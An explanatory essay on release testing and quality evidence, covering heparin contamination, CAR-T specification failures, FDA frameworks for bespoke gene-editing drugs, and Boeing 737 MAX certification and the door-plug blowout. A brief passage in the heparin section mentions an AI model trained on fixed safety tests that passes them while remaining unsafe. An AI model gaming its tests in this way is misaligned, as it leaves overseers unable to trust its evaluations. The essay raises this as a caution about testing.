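Heparin is a drug that stops blood from clotting. Doctors use it during surgery and in dialysis, where a machine cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines, and by 2007 much of the world's supply came from China.

In November 2007, children at a dialysis unit in St Louis, Missouri, began having sudden, severe reactions during treatment. *Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin* (Blossom, Kallen and colleagues, 2008) identified 152 reactions in 113 patients across 13 states by the end of January 2008. Patients often became short of breath or nauseous and their blood pressure dropped, usually within half an hour of a dose of heparin.

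The researchers compared 21 dialysis centres that had reported reactions with 23 that hadn't. All 21 used heparin from Baxter, but only one of the other 23 did. Baxter began recalling batches in January 2008. The FDA eventually received reports of 81 deaths in patients with symptoms of this kind, although the reports don't establish that heparin caused the deaths.

The suspect heparin had passed its release tests. The main American test of strength measured how well a sample stopped sheep plasma from clotting. The contaminant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, was made by chemically altering chondroitin sulfate, a cheap substance found in animal cartilage. It also slows clotting, so the plasma test couldn't distinguish pure heparin from a mixture with the same overall effect. The other standard tests weren't designed to detect the contaminant.

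Chemists found the contaminant with more detailed tests. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which uses a strong magnetic field to reveal the structure of molecules, produced signals that pure heparin shouldn't give. Capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules by how fast they move in an electric field, showed a second substance alongside the heparin. Guerrini, Beccati and colleagues then worked out its structure in *Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate is a contaminant in heparin associated with adverse clinical events* (2008).

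It was still unclear whether the contaminant had caused the reactions. Kishimoto, Viswanathan and colleagues (2008), in *Contaminated Heparin Associated with Adverse Clinical Events and Activation of the Contact System*, tested suspect and normal batches without knowing which were which. The contaminant activated chemical pathways in human plasma that can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. The researchers then made the contaminant themselves and gave it to pigs, whose blood pressure fell. These results and the evidence from the dialysis centres make a strong case that the contaminant was responsible.

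FDA suspected that someone had added the substance deliberately to save money, but investigators never publicly established who. FDA also lacked evidence about the manufacturing process, because it had approved the Chinese plant that supplied Baxter without inspecting it, after confusing it with another plant with a similar name. An inspection might not have exposed the fraud, though. The contaminant could have entered the crude heparin before it reached the plant, in which case workers there could have followed every instruction and still produced a dangerous drug.

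The FDA published the two detection methods in March 2008 so that companies could screen their stock, and USP added them to the American standard in June. A second revision, which took effect in October 2009, replaced the sheep plasma test with one that measures heparin's effect on particular clotting proteins. It also limited galactosamine, a sugar that chondroitin contains but that should be nearly absent from pure heparin.

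### Rare defects and unanticipated defects

The detection formula assumes that the test recognises every defective unit in the sample. To drop that assumption, let *s* be the chance that the test recognises a defective unit. If its mistakes are independent from one unit to the next, the chance of detection becomes

1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

In the sterility example, *s* is close to 1 but *p* is tiny. A larger sample would help, but the company would have to test thousands of containers to find contamination at a rate of one in 1,000. For heparin, *p* was close to 1 because the contaminant was mixed through the affected batches, but *s* was close to 0 because the old tests didn't detect it. Using those tests on every vial in the batch would not have revealed the contamination.

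These failures need different remedies. If a defect is rare but understood, a company can design a process to prevent it and measure whether the process works, as with heat sterilization. An unanticipated defect is harder to deal with because nobody has written a test for it. Comparing a sample's whole NMR spectrum with that of known good heparin gives a chemist some chance of noticing an unfamiliar substance, much more than a test that measures only clotting would. Hospital staff gave the first warning in both scandals, at Devonport and in St Louis, when they noticed patients reacting badly.

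Fraud makes the second problem worse, because a cheat who knows the release tests can look for a cheap substance that passes them. An AI developer who trains a model until it does well on a fixed set of safety tests can unintentionally produce a model that passes them but is still unsafe. More questions of the same kind would then miss the fault, just as testing more vials of heparin with sheep plasma would miss the contaminant.

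### What release tests do catch

Release tests are still good at catching large failures of an anticipated kind. The TGA gives equipment malfunction, human error and mix-ups between sterilized and unsterilized goods as reasons to keep the sterility test for most products. Suppose a whole load misses the autoclave and half its bottles contain living bacteria. The chance that 20 bottles picked at random are all clean is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. Even if only a fifth are contaminated, the load has about a 1% chance of passing.

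Validating a sterilization cycle doesn't show whether a particular trolley of bottles went through it. A record might reveal that a trolley was missed, but a worker who confuses two trolleys may also fill in the wrong record. The sterility test examines the bottles themselves, so it can catch the error even when the records look correct.

Tests also remain useful after an unexpected failure. Once chemists knew about the contaminant in heparin, they could test every new batch for it, which made it harder for a supplier to use the same contaminant again undetected. TGA notes that the sterility test is the only analytical method regulators have for checking whether a finished product is sterile. If they suspect that a company has falsified its sterilization records, they can take bottles from the warehouse and test them.

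## Cell therapies: a new batch for every patient

In CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment made from the patient's own immune cells, a batch may be a single bag that only that patient can use.

The treatment relies on T cells, white blood cells that kill infected or abnormal cells. Scientists give them the gene for a chimeric antigen receptor (CAR), an artificial protein that lets the T cells recognise a marker on cancer cells. Tisagenlecleucel, made by Novartis, was the first CAR-T treatment that FDA approved. It attacks B cells, which turn cancerous in a common childhood leukaemia. In the main trial, 81% of patients were in remission within three months, which led to approval in 2017 (Rossoff, Baggott and colleagues, 2021, *Out-of-specification tisagenlecleucel does not compromise safety or efficacy*).

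Manufacturing begins at the hospital, where a machine draws the patient's blood, keeps the white cells and returns the rest. The hospital freezes the cells and ships them to a factory. Workers there pick out the T cells and add tiny magnetic beads that stimulate these cells to divide. They then add a disabled virus that carries the CAR gene into the cells' DNA. After the cells have multiplied for several days, workers remove the beads, wash the cells and freeze them for the journey back. The patient has a short course of chemotherapy and then receives the cells through a drip.

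This usually takes weeks, and some patients can't wait. Of the 200 young patients in the database that Rossoff and colleagues used, eight died or became too ill before they could receive their cells. For another five, the factory could not make a product at all.

### Validating a process with other people's cells

A tablet maker can buy more powder for its qualification batches, but a CAR-T company can't practise on cells that a patient needs, so it makes many of these batches from healthy volunteers' cells. They can show that the equipment works and that staff can follow the procedure without contaminating anything. They provide less evidence of how well the process works with cells from a sick child. The patients in the database had typically been through three earlier lines of treatment, and chemotherapy can leave T cells scarce and slow to grow. Companies have to get the missing evidence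 from clinical trial batches and from monitoring after approval.

Technicians can test the process by dividing one donor's cells in half and putting each half through it separately. The halves start out the same, so any difference between the finished products comes from the process or the measurements.

Suppose a company does this with many donors and measures viability, the percentage of cells that are alive at the end. If the differences between halves have a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, the process itself has a standard deviation of 2.8/√2, or about 2 points, because both halves vary. If viability across all patients has a standard deviation of 6 points, differences between patients have a standard deviation of √(6² − 2²), or about 5.7 points. In this example, even a perfectly repeatable process would reduce the overall standard deviation only from 6 points to 5.7.

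The patient's own cells can affect whether a product meets its specification. *Peripheral Blood CD4/CD8 Ratio Predicts Out‐of‐Specification Products in Lisocabtagene Maraleucel Manufacturing* (Hirano, Tatetsu and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, looked back at 22 lymphoma patients treated with another CAR-T product. Five had received cells that failed the specification. These five patients had a median ratio of CD4 to CD8 cells, the two main kinds of T cell, of 0.22, compared with 0.46 in the other patients. The proposed warning level, a ratio of one third, needs checking in more patients because the study included only five failures.

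Companies can limit this variation by setting requirements for the cells they accept. For tisagenlecleucel, the hospital must collect at least two billion cells with nuclei, and the factory must use them within nine months. Rejecting the poorest starting material also excludes some of the patients with the fewest other options.

### Testing a single bag

The laboratory tests every patient's batch. A typical specification covers these properties:

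| Property | Reason for testing it |
|---|---|
| Identity | A mix-up could give a patient someone else's cells, which might attack the patient's body |
| Viability | Dead cells can't fight the cancer |
| Number of living CAR-T cells | This sets the dose |
| Potency | The cells may carry the receptor but fail to respond to cancer cells |
| Copies of the inserted gene | Each insertion carries a small risk of disrupting a gene and causing cancer |
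| Leftover beads | The beads are only a manufacturing aid and should not reach the patient |
| Sterility | Bacteria in the bag would go straight into the blood |

A common potency test mixes the CAR-T cells with cells that carry the cancer marker and measures how much interferon gamma, a signalling protein, the CAR-T cells release. The test can't show how the cells will behave in the patient, where they must multiply again and may survive for years. Doctors in the United States follow recipients for 15 years, partly to look for cancers that the inserted gene might have caused.

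Testing uses up cells that would otherwise go to the patient. The laboratory can't open 20 containers, as it would for a large batch of injections, so it draws a little liquid from the mixed cells. This works well for viability, because even a small sample contains many thousands of cells, but less well for sterility. If ten bacteria get into a 50-millilitre bag and the laboratory tests half a millilitre, each bacterium has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the sample misses all ten about 90% of the time (0.99^10). Contamination early in manufacture is easier to find because the bacteria multiply along with the T cells.

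The usual sterility test also takes 14 days. Frozen cells last until the result is ready, but fresh ones may survive for only a day or two, and a very sick patient may not be able to wait two weeks. The hospital may then infuse the cells before the test is finished, based on rapid tests, samples taken earlier in the process and the manufacturing records. Unlike in parametric release, the laboratory still finishes the test. If something grows, the doctor can start antibiotics but can't remove the cells from the patient.

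### When the patient's only batch fails

A drug company that rejects a batch of tablets loses money and makes another. When a cell therapy batch fails, a child with advanced leukaemia may be too ill for a second collection of cells, or may die before the factory can process them. Jenna Rossoff, who led the tisagenlecleucel study, told Healio (2022) that doctors often don't know whether to use a failed product or try another treatment that probably won't work.

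American rules sometimes allow doctors to use it. If a batch of tisagenlecleucel fails its specification for commercial sale but doesn't raise a serious safety concern, the doctor can request it through the company's managed access programme, provided that collecting more cells isn't feasible. The doctor can also apply to FDA for permission to treat that one patient with an investigational drug.

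*Efficacy and safety of tisagenlecleucel in Japanese adult patients* describes a similar procedure for a trial patient whose cells failed the viability test. The company that ran the trial assessed the risks to quality, safety and effectiveness. The doctor then judged whether the likely benefit justified those risks, and the patient consented. The patient's cancer went into complete remission without a severe reaction to the cells.

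Failures are more common than in tablet manufacture. In Rossoff's study, 24 of the 185 patients who received tisagenlecleucel, or 13%, got a product outside the specification. *CAR T-Cell Therapy for B-Cell non-Hodgkin Lymphoma and Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* summarises an early registry report in which 21 of 47 lymphoma patients, or 45%, got such a product. The groups were small and had different diseases, and the rates leave out patients who did not receive their failed product.

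Rossoff and colleagues collected records from 15 American children's hospitals and compared the 24 patients with the 161 whose products had passed:

| Outcome | Failed specification (24 patients) | Met specification (161 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete remission at 28 days | 83% | 85% |
| Alive at 12 months | 85% | 70% |
| Alive at 12 months without relapse or treatment failure | 55% | 51% |
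| Severe cytokine release syndrome (a dangerous immune reaction) | 17% | 19% |
| Nerve or brain side effects | 8% | 22% |
| Infections | 54% | 37% |

None of the differences in remission or side effects was statistically significant, but with only 24 patients in one group, the study could easily have missed a real one. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in remission rates runs from 18 percentage points worse with failed products to 14 points better. The higher survival among patients with failed products is probably due to chance or to how doctors selected them, since it would be strange if failing a specification helped. Several of the researchers had consulted for Novartis or received research funding from it.

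Of the 24 products that failed, 17 did so because fewer than 80% of their cells were alive. All 17 had a viability of at least 70%, the minimum in many of the original trials, so the commercial limit was stricter than the one used to gather much of the evidence for the treatment. Rossoff and colleagues conclude that some of the limits are probably stricter than necessary. That is reasonable for viability, but there is hardly any evidence for the other properties, because only two products failed the potency test, one had too many beads, and four failed on the number or age of the collected cells. All 24 patients received a dose within the approved range, so the study can't show what happens when the dose is too low.

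Process capability (Cpk) depends heavily on the choice of limit. Suppose viability averages 88% with a standard deviation of 6 points, as in the earlier example, and follows a bell curve. With a limit of 80%, Cpk is 8/18, or 0.44, and about 9% of batches fail, roughly the share of treated patients in the study whose cells fell short on viability. With a limit of 70%, the same process making the same cells has a Cpk of 1.0, and about one batch in 700 fails. To choose between the limits, the company needs to know how viability affects patients, and doctors who follow up patients given failed products are among the few people who can find out.

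### A gene-editing drug for one infant

CAR-T products vary from patient to patient because the patients' cells differ, even though the company intends to make the same product each time. Some gene-editing drugs vary by design, because each corrects a different mutation.

In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated an infant, KJ Muldoon, with a drug made only for him. He had CPS1 deficiency, which keeps the liver from clearing ammonia, a toxic waste product of digesting protein. He was sick enough to be on the list for a liver transplant. According to OTS's *FDAs Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026), the FDA cleared the experimental treatment after a one-week review.

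The drug had three main parts. Messenger RNA carried the instructions for making an editing enzyme, a guide RNA directed the enzyme to KJ's mutation, and tiny fatty particles delivered both into his liver cells. Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies* reports that the treatment had edited 42% of liver cells in mice. KJ was later able to eat more protein while taking less medicine. His improvement is encouraging, but one case can't show how reliably the approach works.

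For another child with a different mutation in the same gene, scientists might need to change only the guide RNA. Repeating the whole development programme would be wasteful, and there would be too few patients for an ordinary trial. Peter Marks, then head of the FDA's biologics centre, noted in 2024 that the human genome has three billion letters that can go wrong. "I don't think we can have three billion visits to the FDA a year," he said, as quoted in BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy*.

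FDA officials outlined an alternative in November 2025 and published draft guidance in February 2026. The draft, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), covers treatments for so few patients that a randomised trial usually isn't feasible. The developer identifies the abnormality that causes the disease, targets it or something closely connected to it, and confirms that the treatment hit its target. The developer also needs good records of how the disease progresses without treatment, and has to show that treated patients do better than expected from those records. FDA expects one well-controlled clinical study, possibly a very small one, with supporting evidence from the laboratory or elsewhere.

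The manufacturing rules are less flexible. The company still has to validate its process before approval, but it may use qualification batches from a similar product made by the same process at the same site. It also needs a potency test that it can adapt to each mutation.

### What carries over when the guide changes

A second draft, FDA's *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in the Development of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2026), explains in more detail which evidence a company may reuse. The easiest evidence to reuse concerns features that don't depend on the particular product, such as a laboratory method. Evidence about what the product is or does is harder to transfer. For a new guide RNA, the draft works out roughly as follows:

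| Evidence from the earlier product | Use for the new product |
|---|---|
| Purity test for the guide RNA | Reusable after a check that the new sequence doesn't affect its accuracy or precision |
| Release limits | May stay the same if the guides have a similar size and structure and the company makes them the same way |
| Qualification batches | May reduce the number of new ones |
| Shelf life | Can support the claim, but approval still requires long-term data on the new product |
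| Where the fatty particles go in the body | Reusable if the particles are similar and the new contents don't change their behaviour |
| Identity and potency | The company tests each product |
| Editing of the intended site | Scientists test each pairing of enzyme and guide in human cells with the mutation |
| Edits in the wrong place | The search method may carry over, but FDA generally recommends new results |

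The company has to justify each use of old data. When FDA (2026) announced the draft in June, it said this applied "in all cases".

The last row of the table matters most for safety. A typical guide matches a stretch of about 20 DNA letters, but the enzyme sometimes cuts or edits a site that matches imperfectly. In a random sequence as long as the human genome, counting both strands, about 180 places would differ from any given 20-letter target by three letters or fewer. Most would lack a short neighbouring sequence that the enzyme also needs, but several might remain, and a new guide would have a different set. Years of safe use with the old guide would therefore be no evidence that the new one is free of such sites. In April 2026, FDA issued separate draft guidance on using DNA sequencing to find edits at unintended sites.

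A CAR-T company can reuse evidence in a similar way. If two edited products use the same type of cell and their receptors have an identical binding region, safety data about what that region binds to may carry over from one to the other. The draft also allows a company to apply what it has learned about temperature, acidity and cell density to similar products.

### Setting the limits in advance

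In October 2026, FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026) proposed a way to approve a family of gene-editing drugs under one licence. The proposal is open for comment until 27 November. Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains its main idea, the "individualized feature space", which limits how far the editing components may vary. The company supports these limits with clinical data and specifies laboratory tests of safety and activity that each new version must pass.

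After approval, the company could usually add a version that falls within the limits using only laboratory data. It would also need clinical data if FDA considers the link between laboratory results and effects in patients poorly understood for that version. All versions must be designed to produce the same editing result and to treat a disease caused by mutations in a single gene.

One early candidate is a treatment that Beam Therapeutics is developing for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which the body can't properly break down part of the protein in food. The current trial includes patients with several mutations, according to BioSpace. If a company tested versions for four mutations and all four worked, those results alone would be weak evidence for a fifth, just as three good batches of tablets are weak evidence by themselves. The case for approving the fifth version would therefore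 rest mainly on understanding how the drug works and on laboratory tests that predict its effects, much as the case for heat sterilization rests on the measured death rate of spores.

Patient groups have objected to parts of the plan. They warn in an article posted by Friends of Cancer Research that requiring a well-documented natural course could exclude many rare diseases, since doctors may have seen only a few cases. Some also want more flexibility on manufacturing. Both requests are understandable, but granting either would remove evidence that partly makes up for the lack of a large trial. All these FDA documents are still drafts, and it isn't yet clear how strictly the agency will judge the first applications.

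Under this approach, a company can validate a process even when no two of its products are alike, if it knows how far they may safely differ and tests each one. An AI developer could try something similar after changing only one part of a training recipe, such as the examples used in safety training. Evidence that the computers ran the code correctly might carry over, but the developer might need new evidence about how the model behaves. It would also need tests that reliably predict the new model's behaviour in use. Where FDA lacks such tests for a gene-editing drug, it asks for data from patients.

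## The Boeing 737 MAX: approved design and individual aircraft

A CAR-T company expects its batches to differ because its patients differ, but every Boeing 737 MAX of a given model should match the same approved drawings, apart from options such as seating.

The MAX has had serious failures in both design and manufacture. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, partly because of a flaw in the approved design. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another MAX in flight because four bolts were missing.

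### Approving the design

The American rules are in Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces. GovInfo's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* reproduces the 2021 edition. A manufacturer first applies for a type certificate. It submits the "type design", along with the test reports and calculations that show the design meets the safety rules. The type design includes the drawings and specifications, the materials and manufacturing processes that determine the aircraft's strength, and any other data needed to judge later aircraft by comparison. The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe. If the existing rules don't adequately cover an unusual feature, the agency writes special conditions for it.

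Test results apply to the design only if the test aircraft match it. If the drawings call for wing panels 3 millimetres thick but the factory fitted 4-millimetre panels to the test aircraft, passing a load test would be poor evidence about the wings that customers will fly on. The manufacturer must therefore do a conformity inspection before presenting an aircraft or part for an official test. Inspectors check that the materials meet their specifications, the parts match the drawings, and workers made and assembled them as the design specifies. The manufacturer gives the FAA a statement of conformity, and normally can't change anything between the inspection and the test.

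Flight tests for an airliner include at least 150 hours of operation to show that its equipment is reliable, or 300 hours if it uses a type of turbine engine that no certified aircraft has used before. Even 300 hours without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that failures happen less than about once in 100 hours. A fault that could destroy an airliner must be shown to be far rarer than that, so engineers also have to analyse how each system could fail, much as microbiologists extrapolate from a death curve.

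In January 2012, Boeing applied to add the MAX to the existing certificate for the 737, a design the FAA first approved in 1967, instead of applying for a new certificate. Part 21 requires a new certificate only when a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to repeat substantially the whole investigation. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to show that the change and any areas it affects meet the rules. It can sometimes use older versions of the rules, for example for parts that the change doesn't affect. The FAA must then decide how much of the old evidence still applies, much as FDA must with a new guide RNA.

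### Approving the factory and each aircraft

A production certificate allows the manufacturer to build duplicates of the approved design. According to FAA's *Production Certificates*, the agency first audits the applicant's organisation, factory and quality system. Part 21 requires the quality system to include 15 elements, such as control of drawings, suppliers, manufacturing processes and parts that don't conform. The manufacturer must tell the FAA immediately about any change to the system that may affect whether its aircraft conform.

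Part 21 doesn't require a manufacturer to build a set number of good aircraft before it gets this certificate. The nearest equivalent to a drug maker's qualification batches is the first article inspection, which is meant to show at the outset that a manufacturing process can produce parts that match the design. FAA inspectors don't have to review these inspections, according to *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department.

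Finally, each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. The current rule, in eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, entitles an aircraft built under a production certificate to an airworthiness certificate "without further showing". The FAA may still inspect the aircraft, but it doesn't have to. A manufacturer that has only a type certificate faces closer checks:

| | With a production certificate | With only a type certificate |
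|---|---|---|
| Main evidence that the aircraft conforms | The audited quality system | A statement of conformity for each aircraft, and an FAA inspection |
| FAA inspection of each aircraft | Optional | Required |
| Production flight test | Every aircraft, unless exported unassembled | Every aircraft |
| Time limit | None, unless the FAA sets one | Normally six months after the type certificate |

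The six-month limit exists partly because these inspections take up a lot of the FAA's time. The FAA warns manufacturers to expect delays, and after six months it normally stops inspecting their aircraft. A new manufacturer therefore relies on product evidence at first and has to build up enough process evidence to replace some of it.

The production flight test is much shorter than the tests for the type certificate. For production under a type certificate, Part 21 requires pilots to check that the new aircraft has the same range and degree of control as the prototype, that the systems they operate in flight give normal readings, and that the instruments are marked correctly. Other checks take place on the ground. The test could reveal a badly adjusted control or a faulty instrument, but because it compares the aircraft with the prototype, it could easily miss a fault that both share.

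### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

Boeing employees do much of the certification work. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post, reports that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. The FAA could not repeat all of Boeing's analysis, and Boeing's engineers often know more about the aircraft than the FAA's do.

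Since 2009, the FAA has delegated work to manufacturers through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. Boeing's ODA unit consists of employees whom the FAA has authorised to carry out inspections and issue airworthiness certificates. They can also make engineering decisions about parts that don't match the approved design. They represent the FAA in this work, but Boeing pays them. The FAA supervises the unit, and in 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years.

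An employee who refuses to sign can delay an expensive delivery. Boeing therefore has to give members of the unit enough time and authority to work without pressure from colleagues. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had not made Boeing provide enough detail about allegations of such pressure. FAA managers had also begun a request to expand the unit's powers without knowing that undue pressure was already being investigated.

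Delegation applies to design as well as production, and it was one of the weaknesses that auditors found after the MAX crashes.

### A flaw in every aircraft

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

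The original version of MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly indicated that this angle was too steep, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots pulled it back up, MCAS could push it down again. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed.

MCAS was part of the approved design, so an inspector could have compared every part and all the software with the approved data before delivery and found a perfect match. The production flight test would not have revealed the problem either, because the prototype also had MCAS and the system caused no trouble while the sensor worked. On the Lion Air aircraft, the faulty sensor was a replacement that mechanics had fitted shortly before the crash. A better inspection of that sensor might have saved the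 flight, but a single faulty sensor could still have caused the same emergency on any other aircraft in the fleet.

Engineers and regulators could have caught the flaw when they assessed the design. In February 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General published a report on how they missed it. According to AVweb's summary, *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, and its guidance on adding new technology to existing aircraft was inadequate. The auditors also found poor communication and weak oversight of Boeing's ODA unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of their recommendations.

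Yet the auditors also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. An attestation that they had followed it would have been true, even though the aircraft was dangerous. However, in a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A record that each step took place can't show that the people involved gave each other accurate information.

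After the second crash, regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months while Boeing redesigned MCAS. The FAA used simulator tests to judge how quickly pilots would react if MCAS failed. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation concluded that Boeing inappropriately influenced those tests. If that is right, even a direct test of the new design was less independent than it looked.

The MAX has since had another problem with its approved design. Its engines have a load reduction device, which limits vibration if something such as a bird strike unbalances them. The Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue* (2026) reports that in 2023 the device filled the cabin of one aircraft and the cockpit of another with smoke. In one case, a bird had struck the right engine of a Southwest Airlines flight from Havana. The device can release more than a quart of engine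 oil when it operates.

One FAA team wanted to change takeoff procedures until a permanent fix was ready, but another feared that this would overload pilots and create new hazards. The second team had the final say and required the manufacturers to update the system. The inspector general later warned that the work of installing the fix was growing as Boeing built more aircraft. When an approved design contains a hazard, each new aircraft that conforms to it adds to the number that need fixing.

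An AI developer can easily check that a copied model has exactly the same weights as the original. But if the original is unsafe, every copy will pass the check and be unsafe in the same way. (The next section covers how regulators assess software and trained models themselves.)

### Four bolts missing from one aircraft

Some versions of the 737 have openings for extra exits, which an airline needs only if it installs enough seats. Otherwise, Boeing closes each opening with a door plug, a panel the size of a door. Four bolts stop the plug from sliding upwards and coming free.

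On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737-9 about six minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. The aircraft was climbing through 14,830 feet with 177 people on board. The sudden loss of pressure sucked some passengers' belongings out of the aircraft and swung open the cockpit door, injuring a flight attendant. Seven passengers had minor injuries. The plug was found in a Portland neighbourhood two days later.

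The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, reported in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that marks on the plug showed the four bolts were already missing before the accident. Without them, the plug had gradually moved upwards on earlier flights until it came out.

Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug on 18 September 2023 to repair rivets in the fuselage. Boeing's procedures required a record of this work, but nobody made one. Someone closed the plug the next day, when none of the technicians who specialised in the job were working. A record would have led to an inspection of the closed plug. Without the record, nobody inspected it, and Boeing delivered the aircraft at the end of October.

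A missing entry is harder to catch than a bad one. An auditor who checked the paperwork for every recorded opening of a door plug would have found nothing wrong with this aircraft, because nobody had recorded the opening. At Evans Medical, too, workers changed how they ran the autoclave without writing it down. To catch such an omission, someone has to compare the record with the product or with a separate record, as drug makers do when they compare the powder they used with the tablets they made. A reviewer at Boeing might have asked how workers could repair those rivets with the plug closed.

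The production flight test and the final inspection didn't catch it either. The plug stayed in place through repeated flights, and wall panels hid it from people in the cabin. Since November 2019, the FAA rather than Boeing employees had issued all airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so FAA inspectors had certified this aircraft.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Boeing had a voluntary safety management system, a programme for finding hazards before they cause accidents. Investigators found that for two years before the blowout the system was inadequate and did not identify risks proactively. The FAA wasn't formally overseeing it.

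Investigators also criticised the FAA for failing to ensure that Boeing fixed "repetitive and systemic" problems with how it removed parts and recorded the work. The bolts were missing from one aircraft, but these problems could have affected many others. The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, warned that they could just as easily have led to a different manufacturing error.

### What the FAA's inspectors were checking

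The 2024 audit helps explain why the FAA had not dealt with the problem. The FAA's policy required at least 54 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over three years, and inspectors carried out more than 300. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. If each of 300 audits had covered a different process, they would have reached less than 5% of the total. Some audits may cover several processes, but others took place at suppliers and didn't cover final assembly.

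FAA inspectors chose what to audit largely based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They rarely worked outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, so they could miss tasks that Boeing did at other times, such as pressurising or moving aircraft. Boeing could also change the schedule without notice. The company had data showing which areas and shifts at its 787 factory had produced work that needed redoing, but the inspectors did not ask for it when they assessed each area's risk.

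The DOT Office of Inspector General also found that the FAA's database recorded a process only if an inspector found something wrong with it. Suppose the database contains ten drilling faults and ten wiring faults. If inspectors checked 20 drilling jobs and 500 wiring jobs, the fault rates are 50% for drilling and 2% for wiring, but nobody can calculate these rates without the number of satisfactory checks. The system for following up faults couldn't show whether they were repeats of earlier ones, which may be why repeated problems with removing parts did not get more attention.

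These weaknesses make any claim that Boeing's quality has improved harder to verify, because a drop in the number of faults found could mean better work, fewer checks, or checks in the wrong places.

### Who signs for each aircraft

Before the crashes, members of Boeing's ODA unit issued airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. The FAA took over this job on 26 November 2019, while the MAX was still grounded. According to View from the Wing, the agency said it would keep the job until Boeing had "fully functional quality control and verification processes". On 15 February 2022, the FAA also took over issuing certificates for the 787, a larger airliner, because of production problems that included gaps in the fuselage.

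FAA officials tried to return the authority in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for the decision and that problems found in 737 inspections were increasing. The case for the 787 rested on three inspections. Even three perfect inspections would have been as weak as evidence as three good batches of tablets. The door plug blowout a few months later stopped the plan.

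In October 2024, the inspector general reported that the FAA still had no criteria for returning the authority. The agency could therefore decide afterwards which evidence counted. Drug companies write a protocol before qualification partly to prevent this.

The FAA eventually took a more gradual approach, letting Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft from 29 September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. The FAA said it had reviewed Boeing's production quality and that the change would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly (FAA, 2025). On 17 July 2026, it announced that Boeing could issue certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July. It said it had seen "comparable production quality findings" over the previous eight months when Boeing issued the certificates and when the FAA did (FAA, 2026).

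### How much the alternating weeks show

Alternating weeks is a sensible way to compare two groups of inspectors, because changes at the factory should affect both groups about equally. If the FAA had signed for every aircraft in the autumn and Boeing for every aircraft in the spring, such a change could have looked like a difference between the inspectors. The arrangement lasted 42 weeks, so each side would have had about 21, although the FAA bases its conclusion on only the last eight months.

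The FAA's announcement doesn't give the number of findings or aircraft, or any data that an outsider could check. It doesn't define "finding", so a missing label might count the same as a missing bolt. It also doesn't specify how similar the results had to be to count as comparable.

It isn't clear whether these findings came from the people issuing the certificates or from FAA inspectors who were watching production in both sets of weeks. If they came from the inspectors, similar findings would suggest that the factory's work was no worse in Boeing's weeks, but they wouldn't show how well either group carried out the final check.

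Suppose the findings did come from the final checks. The average number of findings per aircraft is the number of defects it arrives with, multiplied by the share that inspectors catch. Very different inspections can therefore produce the same result, as in this invented example:

| | Defects on arrival | Share caught | Findings | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA weeks | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
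| Boeing weeks | 20 | 25% | 5 | 15 |

Alternating weeks between the FAA and Boeing should make the first column roughly equal. But Boeing knew the schedule, so it could have prepared aircraft more carefully for the FAA's weeks or held troublesome ones for its own. There is no evidence that Boeing did either, but the FAA has published nothing that rules it out. Randomly assigning each aircraft to the FAA or Boeing just before the final check would have made this much harder.

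Even if the aircraft were equally good, both groups might have missed most of the defects. If every aircraft had 100 defects and each group caught five, their results would still match. This could plausibly happen because both groups inspect finished aircraft, where panels hide the same bolts from both. The FAA's inspectors didn't notice that the bolts were missing in 2023, so matching their performance doesn't show that Boeing would catch a similar fault.

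Chance also limits what the comparison can show. If each group had made 100 findings, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio between their rates would run from about 0.76 to 1.32. Boeing's inspectors could be catching problems at a rate about a quarter lower than the FAA's, and the totals could still be equal. The interval would be wider still if the findings clustered in a few bad aircraft.

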